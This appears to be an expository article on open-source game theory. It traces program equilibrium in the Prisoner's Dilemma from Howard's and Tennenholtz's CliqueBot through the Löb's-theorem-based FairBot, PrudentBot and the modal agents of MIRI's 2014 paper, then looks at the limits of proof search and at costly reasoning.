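# From Löbian cooperation to open-source game theory and cooperative AI research

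## Games played by programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory is the study of games between agents that can read each other's source code or internal rules. In an ordinary game, each player picks an action without seeing how the other decides. In an open-source game, each player writes a program that reads the other players' programs and then picks an action. Economists studied these games in the 1980s to make an old puzzle about cooperation precise. Computer scientists returned to them in the 2000s with Internet software agents in mind. In the 2010s, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, took them up, followed by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict involving AI systems.

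The model can describe some situations quite literally. In a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities. The charity could publish the system's code, and anyone dealing with the charity could read the code and respond to it. What follows does not apply if the charity keeps the code secret.

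### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work tries out its ideas on one small game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once, to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs (first player's first) are then:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
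| **Player 1 defects** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, from 2 to 3 against a cooperator and from -1 to 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with any probability would gain by shifting that probability to defecting. So both players get 0, though both would get 2 if they cooperated.

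Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change the outcome, because the last round is a one-shot game and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players don't know when the game will end, but it is harder to achieve when they play only once.

In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two fully rational players in the same position will reason in the same way and so make the same choice, and of the two outcomes with matching choices, mutual cooperation is the better one. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". But nothing in the game lets one player's choice determine the other's. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided questions of free will and backwards causation by replacing the two people with two programs,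 for which "reasons in the same way" has a meaning that a machine can check.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

Take any game and call it the base game. In the program game built on it, each player submits a program that receives the other players' programs as input and then chooses an action, or a probability for each action. The base game fixes the payoffs as before. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game: no player gains by submitting a different program. In symbols, for two players, the pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if

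u₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ u₁(p′, p₂) for every program p′,

and likewise for player 2.

The term "program equilibrium" comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. His definition requires every program to output an action, so he used a language without loops, in which every program halts. He also imposed a heavy loss on any player who submitted a malformed program.

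The simplest interesting entry for the Prisoner's Dilemma is one that later writers named CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = my code:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so player 2's CliqueBot defects, and player 1 gets 0 by defecting or -1 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it produces the cooperation that the base game rules out.

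Defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating if the other player's action is fixed. In the program game, the other player's action depends on the code a player submits, so a player can't switch to defection and assume the other's action will stay the same. DefectBot, the program that always defects, is therefore no longer a dominant choice. Against CliqueBot it gets 0, while a second CliqueBot would get 2. Reading code adds a cooperative equilibrium to the game, but two DefectBots still form an equilibrium.

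CliqueBot also does no reasoning about payoffs, as Filan remarked in the interview, because it only compares two strings. Any rationality involved is that of the people who chose to submit it.

At least three people found this program. Howard, at the London School of Economics, called it MIRROR and credited the idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads. Binmore thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. In a note at the end of his article, Howard says he learned just before printing that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Tennenholtz rediscovered the program in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the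 MIRI paper that gave CliqueBot its name, credits all three. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) adds a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein to the list of early treatments of program games.

Tennenholtz's language lets a program refer to its own text. Howard's programs could not do this, so each needed a copy of its own code to compare with the opponent's, but a and complete copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on forever. Howard solved this by splitting the program into two parts. The first part consists of instructions, and the second is the first part repeated in quotation marks. The instructions tell the program to check that the opponent's code begins with the quoted text and continues with that same text in quotation marks. Any code that passes is identical to the program's own. Programmers call this trick quining. Howard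 printed a working version in BASIC, 37 lines long.

Howard then imagined a tournament in which each program plays every other program once. With five DefectBots and five CliqueBots, and the payoffs used here, each CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 0 against each DefectBot, for a total of 8. Each DefectBot scores 0. (Howard's own table gave 1 for mutual defection, so his totals were 13 for each CliqueBot and 9 for each DefectBot.) A few invaders in a population of CliqueBots would also do badly.

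Howard's method doesn't need the two programs to be copies of each other. A small change to the algorithm yields two different programs, P and Q, where P cooperates only with Q and Q only with P, so neither cooperates with a copy of itself. Howard used this to answer the possible objection that two copies of the same program are a single individual and so aren't playing a real game.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

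The same trick supports many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A player's punishment payoff is the most it can secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0 for both players, because the harshest thing the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by each choosing some probability of cooperating. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its punishment payoff.

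In an equilibrium, every player gets at least its punishment payoff, because a player who would get less could switch to a program that secures that payoff. To show that any agreed behaviour meeting this condition can be an equilibrium, Tennenholtz wrote a single program for everyone to submit. It lists the agreed behaviour of each player and the punishment for each player. If all the submitted texts match, each copy plays its player's agreed part. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player.

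As an example, let player 1 always cooperate and let player 2 cooperate 60% of the time. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, the average payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q. With p = 1 and q = 0.6 that gives player 1 a payoff of 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and player 2 a payoff of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. Both players submit this text:

```
if opponent's code = my code:
    if I am player 1: cooperate
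    if I am player 2: cooperate with probability 0.6, otherwise defect
otherwise:
    defect
```

Although the deal favors player 2, neither player gains by submitting a different program. Player 1 would get at most 0 instead of 0.8, and player 2 would get at most 0 instead of 2.4. The deal remains an equilibrium even if player 2 cooperates less often, as long as player 1's payoff, 3q − 1, is at least 0, which requires player 2 to cooperate at least one time in three. The theorem therefore shows much about which outcomes programs can sustain but little about which one the players will reach. They have to agree on one beforehand.

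Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after an older one about repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) describes how, in the older theorem, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any feasible payoffs that are individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Players in a repeated game are deterred by the threat of punishment in future rounds, whereas a program game can punish a deviation within its single round because the other program reads the deviation before anyone acts. A program can also read how often its partner cooperates directly from the partner's code, while a player in a repeated game would need many rounds to tell a partner who cooperates 60% of the time from one who cooperates half the time.

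Tennenholtz's players are restricted to randomising independently. This doesn't limit the average payoffs they can reach in this Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's payoff is what it receives minus what it gives, so independent choices can produce every average of the four outcomes' payoffs. The restriction matters in games where players need to match their choices. For example, two people who want to spend the evening together but prefer different places could toss one coin for both. If each tossed a separate coin, they would often end up in different places.

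### An extra space

Suppose two players agree to use CliqueBot and type it separately, but one leaves an extra space after a colon. The two programs would behave identically against any third program. When they play each other, however, each detects that the other's text differs from its own and defects, so each player gets 0 instead of 2. In another example, which Oesterheld gave Filan, one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate".

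Howard pointed out in 1988 that when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, even a difference in spacing creates a new type, whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. He added that this "is scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques, and Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile. Players who can talk beforehand can solve the problem by exchanging a file. But people who write their programs at different times, for systems that do much else besides play this game, are unlikely to write identical text by chance.

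Several patches are possible. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ everywhere else. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's program so that it recognises a family of similar programs as well as itself. A programmer could also give CliqueBot a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues object that somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list, so all the reasoning about which programs to trust happens outside CliqueBot.

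The goal is to write a program that is unexploitable and whose cooperation is robust, but these two properties are in tension. A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back. Cooperation is robust, in the informal sense common in this literature, if it survives harmless differences between the programs' code, such as spacing. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is robust to such differences, but any opponent can exploit it by defecting.

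The term "robust" remains informal. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found it strange that no formal solution concept captured the idea. One difficulty is deciding which differences between programs are harmless. An extra space surely is, but a program that cooperates only 95% of the time is a harder case, and it isn't clear how severely another program should respond to the 5% of cases in which it doesn't cooperate.

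### Programs that run each other

If the spelling of the code shouldn't matter, the natural thing is to look at what the code does. A program has its opponent's text and could run it:

```
Copycat(opponent):
    run opponent on my code
    do whatever it does
```

This program chooses its action by running its opponent. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and extra spaces in an opponent's code don't change its choice. But when two copies of it play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. No copy ever reaches an action, so neither program halts.

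Howard described this infinite regress and considered a time limit, where a program simulates its opponent for N steps and defects if the simulation hasn't finished. The program then always halts, but two such programs with the same limit defect against each other. Each would have to complete a simulation of the other, and a simulation takes longer than the program it simulates, so both run out of time. Giving one of them a larger limit doesn't produce cooperation either. The program with the smaller limit still times out and defects, and the other now has time to finish its simulation and copies that defection. Oesterheld later avoided the problem with the ε-grounded FairBot, which has a small chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent.

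### Provability and Löb's theorem

A reader can also work out what a program will do without running it. If a program counts to a billion and then cooperates, a reader can see within seconds how it ends. A proof is a strict version of such reading. FairBot relies on proof, cooperating if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots play each other, the circularity seems to return, since each one's action depends on a proof about the other's. Determining whether such proofs exist requires a theorem from logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

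The system here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can handle statements about programs and proofs, because both are strings of symbols and strings can be encoded as numbers. So "there is a number that encodes a proof of P in PA" is a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □P and read as "P is provable". *A primer on provability logic*, an online introduction for readers of the MIRI work, explains the box this way.

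The formula □P is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ P. PA ⊢ P is a statement about PA, that it has a proof of P, while □P is a sentence within arithmetic that PA may or may not be able to prove. Any proof of P can be checked line by line within PA, so PA ⊢ P always implies PA ⊢ □P.

Anyone who trusts PA believes □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", for every sentence P, but PA can't prove it for every P. For example, let P be "DefectBot cooperates". PA proves that DefectBot defects, so P is false and □P → P is equivalent to "P is not provable". An inconsistent system proves everything, including P, so if PA proved that P is not provable, it would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system of this kind can do that. So PA, if consistent, can't rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues point out that a stronger system can,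 namely PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", which they call PA+1.

Löb's theorem extends this from false sentences to all sentences:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P but doesn't prove P. Then adding "not P" to PA's axioms creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system is consistent. From "not P" and □P → P, the enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of P. It also proves that if PA has no proof of P, then PA together with "not P" is consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem shows a consistent system of this kind can't do. So PA must prove P.

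Löb's theorem settled a question that the logician Leon Henkin raised in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA can't prove it. Henkin asked whether PA can prove a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. It can, because PA proves □H → H by the construction of H, and Löb's theorem then yields a proof of H.

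By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. To prove P, it is therefore enough to prove this conditional. If a program cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, its code can supply such a conditional.

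## Cooperation by proof in the 2014 MIRI paper

The idea behind FairBot began as a puzzle on LessWrong, a web forum where people around MIRI discussed decision theory. In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich who wrote there as cousin_it, posted *AI cooperation in practice*. He described a program that searches every possible proof up to an enormous length for a proof that it will itself return 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. Several readers expected it to return 0, reasoning that the program would have to know its own output before it could prove what that output was, so the search would fail. Slepnev thought it would return 1. Apart from the length limit, "this program returns 1" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so it is provable by Löb's theorem.

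Slepnev's harder puzzle had two programs, each with access to the other's code. Each searches for a proof that both return the same value, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Slepnev meant this to capture a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Until then people could make the strategy work only for identical programs, and Slepnev wanted it to work even between an AI built by humans and one built by extraterrestrials. He warned that he had studied the logic for only four days and that his proof might be wrong. On the forum's wiki, Cousin it set out the proof in twelve steps, in a page also titled *AI cooperation in practice*. The steps follow the proof of Löb's theorem and add length limits where needed. The two programs can use different proof systems, provided both are strong enough.

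Slepnev then tried to turn the result into an academic article. In a draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, he asked how to state precisely that this cooperation survives small changes to the code, and he answered by defining a set of programs. A program belongs to the set if it never cooperates with a defector and there is a short proof that it cooperates whenever a proof of limited length shows that it and its opponent act alike. Any two members of the set cooperate and form a program equilibrium, however different their code. Readers pointed out gaps in his treatment of proof lengths, and he accepted several corrections. He also reported, in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, that academics were already studying such games. As far as he knew, none had found cooperation through Löb's theorem.

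MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history based on conversations with the contributors, describes how these posts led to a paper. In February 2012 Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics student at Stanford, built on another of Slepnev's models to prove cooperation using PA. Meanwhile, Patrick LaVictoire, a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, was trying to formalise one of Yudkowsky's decision theories as a program, later called Masquerade. In August 2012 Slepnev showed him that Löb's theorem made the program fail, and the next month LaVictoire fixed it by having it move between proof systems of different strengths.

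At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, changes to Masquerade led to a general class of programs called modal agents. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software to compute how these programs play each other, and near the end of the workshop Paul Christiano came up with PrudentBot. LaVictoire posted a preprint on LessWrong in June 2013. In December, Benja Fallenstein found a gap in the argument and patched it. The revised paper, by Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, came out in January 2014.

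Löb's theorem is fairly obscure, and Oesterheld told Filan he didn't know how anyone had thought to connect it with cooperation. Filan guessed that people around MIRI were already thinking about the theorem because it was an obstacle to self-trust. A program that acts only on what it can prove to be good might have to decide whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves to be good really is good. That is □P → P again, which a system can prove only for a P that it already proves, so the successor could add nothing.

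Filan said that none of the authors had confirmed this, so it remains a conjecture. Slepnev's 2010 post already cited Löb's theorem, and MIRI's account of the history starts from formal models of decision theory without mentioning self-trust. However, MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes LaVictoire as saying that MIRI papers cite the theorem so often partly because it bears on agents that modify themselves.

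### Two FairBots that differ in their code

FairBot searches for a simpler statement than Slepnev's programs did, namely that its opponent cooperates:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If a FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the proof that they cooperate takes two lines. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if P is provable, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA proves P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses this short version to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

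Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the two players here are the same program, and they give a second proof that doesn't depend on it. Suppose two people write FairBot separately, so that the texts differ. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can establish from the code that A is equivalent to □B and that B is equivalent to □A. The proof then goes as follows:

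1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable, in symbols □(A ∧ B).
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of A and a proof of B, so □A and □B both hold.
3. □B makes FairBot 1 cooperate, which is A, and □A makes FairBot 2 cooperate, which is B.
4. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code and basic facts about proofs, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

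PA thus proves B, so FairBot 1 finds the proof it searches for and cooperates. FairBot 2 does the same, and each player gets 2.

Two FairBots avoid the circularity that stopped Copycat because neither has to wait for the other to finish. Each looks for a finite proof that the other cooperates, and that proof exists. Their cooperation doesn't depend on PA's other theorems being true, but FairBot's safety does. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so it can't be exploited as long as everything PA proves is true. No program can then get more than 2 against FairBot, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

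Two FairBots cooperate, although one might equally expect each to defect because the other does. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to FairBot's looking for a proof of cooperation rather than a proof of defection. Oesterheld made the same point to Filan by replacing the actions with neutral labels. A program that outputs label 1 if it can prove that its opponent does, and label 2 otherwise, will output label 1 against its copy, whatever the labels stand for. If label 1 means "defect", both programs defect. The programmer therefore has to choose which action the program tries to prove, since the proof works the same way whichever outcome is better.

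This cooperation is far less fragile than CliqueBot's, because it doesn't depend on spacing or programming language. The two FairBots don't even need the same proof system, as long as both of their systems can prove everything that some common system can, and that common system is strong enough to carry out the argument above. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and the other uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The two still cooperate, but the second FairBot can now be exploited. If an opponent is programmed to cooperate only if PA is inconsistent, this FairBot can "prove" that the opponent cooperates, when in fact it defects.

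### Computing outcomes world by world

Finding a new proof for every pair of programs would be slow work. Barasz and colleagues therefore define a class of programs whose games they can settle by a routine calculation. Write X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z" and ⊥ for a contradiction. A modal agent is a program X for which PA can prove, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Here φ is a formula built from □ and the ordinary connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if"), and every mention of an action must be inside a box. Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents that serve as test cases. So a modal agent acts only on what is provable about how its opponent treats it and these third parties. An agent that uses no third parties has rank 0, and an agent that uses them has a higher rank than any of them. FairBot's formula is □Z(FairBot), so its rank is 0. CooperateBot and DefectBot also have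 rank 0, since their formulas are "true" and "false".

When two modal agents meet, each one's action appears in the other's formula. Theorems of provability logic guarantee that such a pair of equations always has a solution and that the solution is unique. To find it, one works through a series of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. They are a bookkeeping device with a single rule for boxes:

□P is true at world n if P is true at every world below n.

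There are no worlds below world 0, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction. From world 1 on, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. "PA is consistent", the negation of □⊥, is therefore false at world 0 and true at all later worlds. Because each action in a modal agent's formula is inside a box, what the agents do at world n depends only on the worlds below n, so one can work out their actions world by world, starting at world 0.

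*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* states that a modal agent's behaviour is eventually constant, which makes the procedure useful. The action the agent settles on is its real action, assuming that PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on are all consistent, where each system after PA adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. The worlds also show how strong a system must be to prove the outcome. PA proves what holds at every world, PA+1 what holds from world 1 on, and PA+2 what holds from world 2 on.

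FairBot against DefectBot is a simple example. FairBot cooperates if it's provable that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot never does, so FairBot's formula becomes □⊥. FairBot cooperates at world 0, where every boxed statement is true, and defects at every later world, so in reality it defects. Arbital's *Modal combat* notes that PA+1 can prove this defection. PA can't, because the proof would establish PA's consistency.

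Two FairBots cooperate at world 0 because both boxes are true there. Both boxes are still true at world 1 because both FairBots cooperated at world 0, so they cooperate again, and the same reasoning applies at every later world. This result agrees with the proof by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and Herreshoff's software does these calculations automatically. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula of provability logic, but the formulas for the programs here are short, and *A primer on provability logic* reports that the software was efficient enough to verify the paper's examples.

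### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, though it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, a judgment that Oesterheld's later work takes up. PrudentBot corrects it by adding a check on how the opponent treats DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
    and PA+1 proves that opponent defects against DefectBot:
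        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

An opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot doesn't make its cooperation depend on anything, so PrudentBot has nothing to lose by defecting against it. The check on DefectBot makes PrudentBot a modal agent of rank 1. In symbols its formula is

□Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

The part after the second box means "if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot". Proving this in PA is equivalent to proving in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

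If the opponent is FairBot, it cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, but the conditional is still true there because "PA is consistent" is false. From world 1 on, FairBot defects against DefectBot, so the conditional is true there too. PrudentBot's check on DefectBot therefore succeeds at every world, which leaves the same circular dependence as between two FairBots. PrudentBot cooperates if FairBot's cooperation is provable, and FairBot cooperates if PrudentBot's is. Both boxes are true at world 0, so both programs cooperate there and then at every later world.

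With CooperateBot as the opponent, the first check always succeeds. The other check's conditional is now "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". Since CooperateBot never defects, the conditional is true only where "PA is consistent" is false, at world 0. Its box is true at world 0, and also at world 1, because only world 0 is below it. The box is false from world 2 on, because the conditional is false at world 1. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects at all later worlds. In reality it defects and gets 3.

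If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it couldn't cooperate with FairBot, because PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot and PA can't. *Intuitive cooperation* explains the paper through a story in which PA is a trustworthy man called Shady who can't vouch for himself. PA+1 is a friend of his whom the players bring in to vouch for him. The table compares PrudentBot with a variant that uses PA for both checks (C stands for cooperate and D for defect).

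| Action | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PA-only variant against FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PA-only variant | C | C | D | D |

The PA-only variant defects at world 1 because its check covers world 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot starts defecting at world 2, so the two end in mutual defection. The variant fails to cooperate with its own copy for the same reason. PrudentBot does cooperate with its copy because, like FairBot, it cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects against it afterwards.

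Only PrudentBot's check that the opponent defects against DefectBot needs a system stronger than PA. Barasz and colleagues point out that using a system far stronger than PA+1 for this check would let PrudentBot cooperate with opponents whose defection against DefectBot is harder to prove. PrudentBot would be just as safe, because it would still require a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it.

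### What modal agents cannot do

A modal agent responds only to its opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues show that if PA can prove that two programs act alike against every opponent, every modal agent treats the two alike. This makes part of the informal idea of robustness precise, since a program never loses a modal agent's cooperation through a code change that provably leaves its behaviour the same. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that provably behaves the same way.

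A modal agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent treats it, so it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot, because FairBot cooperates with anything that provably cooperates with it and so looks the same to the agent as CooperateBot. To tell the two apart, an agent has to consider how they treat another agent, which is why PrudentBot uses DefectBot as a test case.

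Slepnev had pressed LaVictoire in 2012 to show that some program was optimal, and according to the history, LaVictoire soon found that Masquerade wasn't, by the standard he had proposed. If opponents can be any program, no program is optimal. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so a player who submits X would have done better against that opponent with a different program. Barasz and colleagues find that admitting only modal agents, to exclude such arbitrary opponents, doesn't remove the difficulty.

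Modal agents can still reward and punish behaviour perversely. TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot while PrudentBot gets 0. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents, unless the others duplicate its behaviour.

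JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it behaves identically to FairBot. But it never checks how the opponent treats JustBot itself. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else therefore gets 3 against JustBot. A modal agent can't do this because it has to treat FairBot and JustBot alike, so the best available reply to JustBot is not a modal agent.

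Modal agents also have limited foresight. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. At worlds 0 to K, WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot. From world K + 1 on, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every world from K onwards. CooperateBot meets this condition and gets 2. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot has settled on defecting by some world, and if K is large enough, that happens before WaitFairBot stops acting like DefectBot. Both then defect and get 0. The paper gives only a sketch of the proof. At a September 2013 workshop, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had found that the full proof was harder than LaVictoire expected, and LaVictoire removed it when it threatened to take up too much of the section for a minor result.

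Barasz and colleagues left open whether any sensible standard of optimality exists. They considered PrudentBot good enough for the opponents one might reasonably expect to meet, since nobody has an obvious reason to write TrollBot or JustBot. That is plausible for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theorems don't support this judgment about which opponents are likely.

Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, modal agents can do worse than players who can't read each other. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers contests that only one player can win, such as matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. The game between modal agents has no equilibrium, even if the players choose their agents at random. Every modal agent settles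 on an action at some world, so for any finite group of them, another modal agent can wait until they have all settled and then take the winning action. Choosing at random among infinitely many agents doesn't help, because a finite group of them accounts for nearly all of the probability. Each player could therefore win almost every time if it knew the probabilities with which the other chose its agent. In an equilibrium, both players would have to win almost every time, which is impossible when only one can win.

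Barasz and colleagues also asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their answer was "no, not yet", chiefly because real agents don't exchange perfectly reliable source code. LaVictoire thought these programs were valuable mainly because they provide a simple setting for studying decision theory. He compared this setting to Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which had shown that tough but fair strategies are useful.

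### Searching without a limit

FairBot as defined above isn't an algorithm. It is supposed to defect if no proof of its opponent's cooperation exists, but a program that searches through all proofs can never conclude that none exists. Against DefectBot it would search forever and never act. No cleverer search avoids this, since no algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA proves it.

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter workshop version of the paper, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that their agents are computationally intractable. They assume that each agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a statement is provable, and defend this as a simplification that makes the proofs easier to follow. A real program could search all proofs up to some length N and defect if it finds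 none. They state that their theorems still hold if N is large enough, because versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Slepnev's programs had length limits from the beginning, so the idea never depended on an oracle. But the 2014 papers leave the construction of the limited programs to "the interested reader" and don't specify how large N must be. Critch later worked out a length-limited version in detail. The world-by-world procedure always finishes, but it doesn't fill the gap because it starts from the two agents' formulas. A program in a real game receives arbitrary code and would first have to work out whether any such formula describes it.

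One of Slepnev's readers suggested saving most of the computation by having each program come with a proof that it will cooperate if it receives a valid proof in return. The other program would then only have to check a proof, which is much easier than finding one. But the programmers would have to agree on this exchange beforehand, and FairBot was meant to make such agreements unnecessary.

Oesterheld doubted that one could prove much about the programs people use in practice, even with a limited search for proofs. He and Filan both took the proofs to stand for well-founded beliefs that agents have about each other, and Filan hoped that something like Löb's theorem would hold for such beliefs. On that reading, the theorems describe a possibility but don't establish whether it extends to beliefs that fall short of proof.

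### Paying to read the opponent

Proof search also takes effort, and even a small penalty for it upsets the equilibrium between two FairBots. Suppose each program loses a small ε from its payoff for each layer of boxes in its formula. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε because its formula has a box inside another box.

If player 2 submits FairBot, player 1 gets 2 − ε by also submitting FairBot but the full 2 by submitting CooperateBot, so CooperateBot is the best reply. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, which gets the full 3, and the best reply to DefectBot is DefectBot. FairBot is the best reply to PrudentBot, since it gets the same cooperation with a smaller deduction. If each player has to pick one of these four programs, the only equilibrium is a pair of DefectBots, with a payoff of 0 each. CliqueBot's equilibrium doesn't break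 down in this way, because CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot.

Cooperation returns if the players may choose their programs at random. Suppose player 2 submits CooperateBot with probability c, PrudentBot with probability p, and FairBot the rest of the time. Player 1's average payoffs are then:

- CooperateBot: 2 − 3p, because it gets -1 instead of 2 whenever it meets PrudentBot.
- FairBot: 2 − ε, because it cooperates with all three and pays for one layer.
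- PrudentBot: 2 + c − 2ε, because it gets 3 instead of 2 whenever it meets CooperateBot, and pays for two layers.

The three payoffs are equal if p = ε/3 and c = ε. With ε = 0.03, player 2 submits CooperateBot 3% of the time, PrudentBot 1% of the time and FairBot 96% of the time, and each of the three programs gets 1.97 on average. DefectBot would get only 0.09, because it gains only against CooperateBot. If both players randomise like this, neither can gain by changing programs, and each gets what two FairBots would get after the deduction for their proofs.

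The small share of PrudentBots keeps the mixture in balance. CooperateBot avoids the penalty for reading its opponent, but it loses exactly as much on average when PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot takes a penalty for its extra layer and recovers that loss by defecting against CooperateBot.

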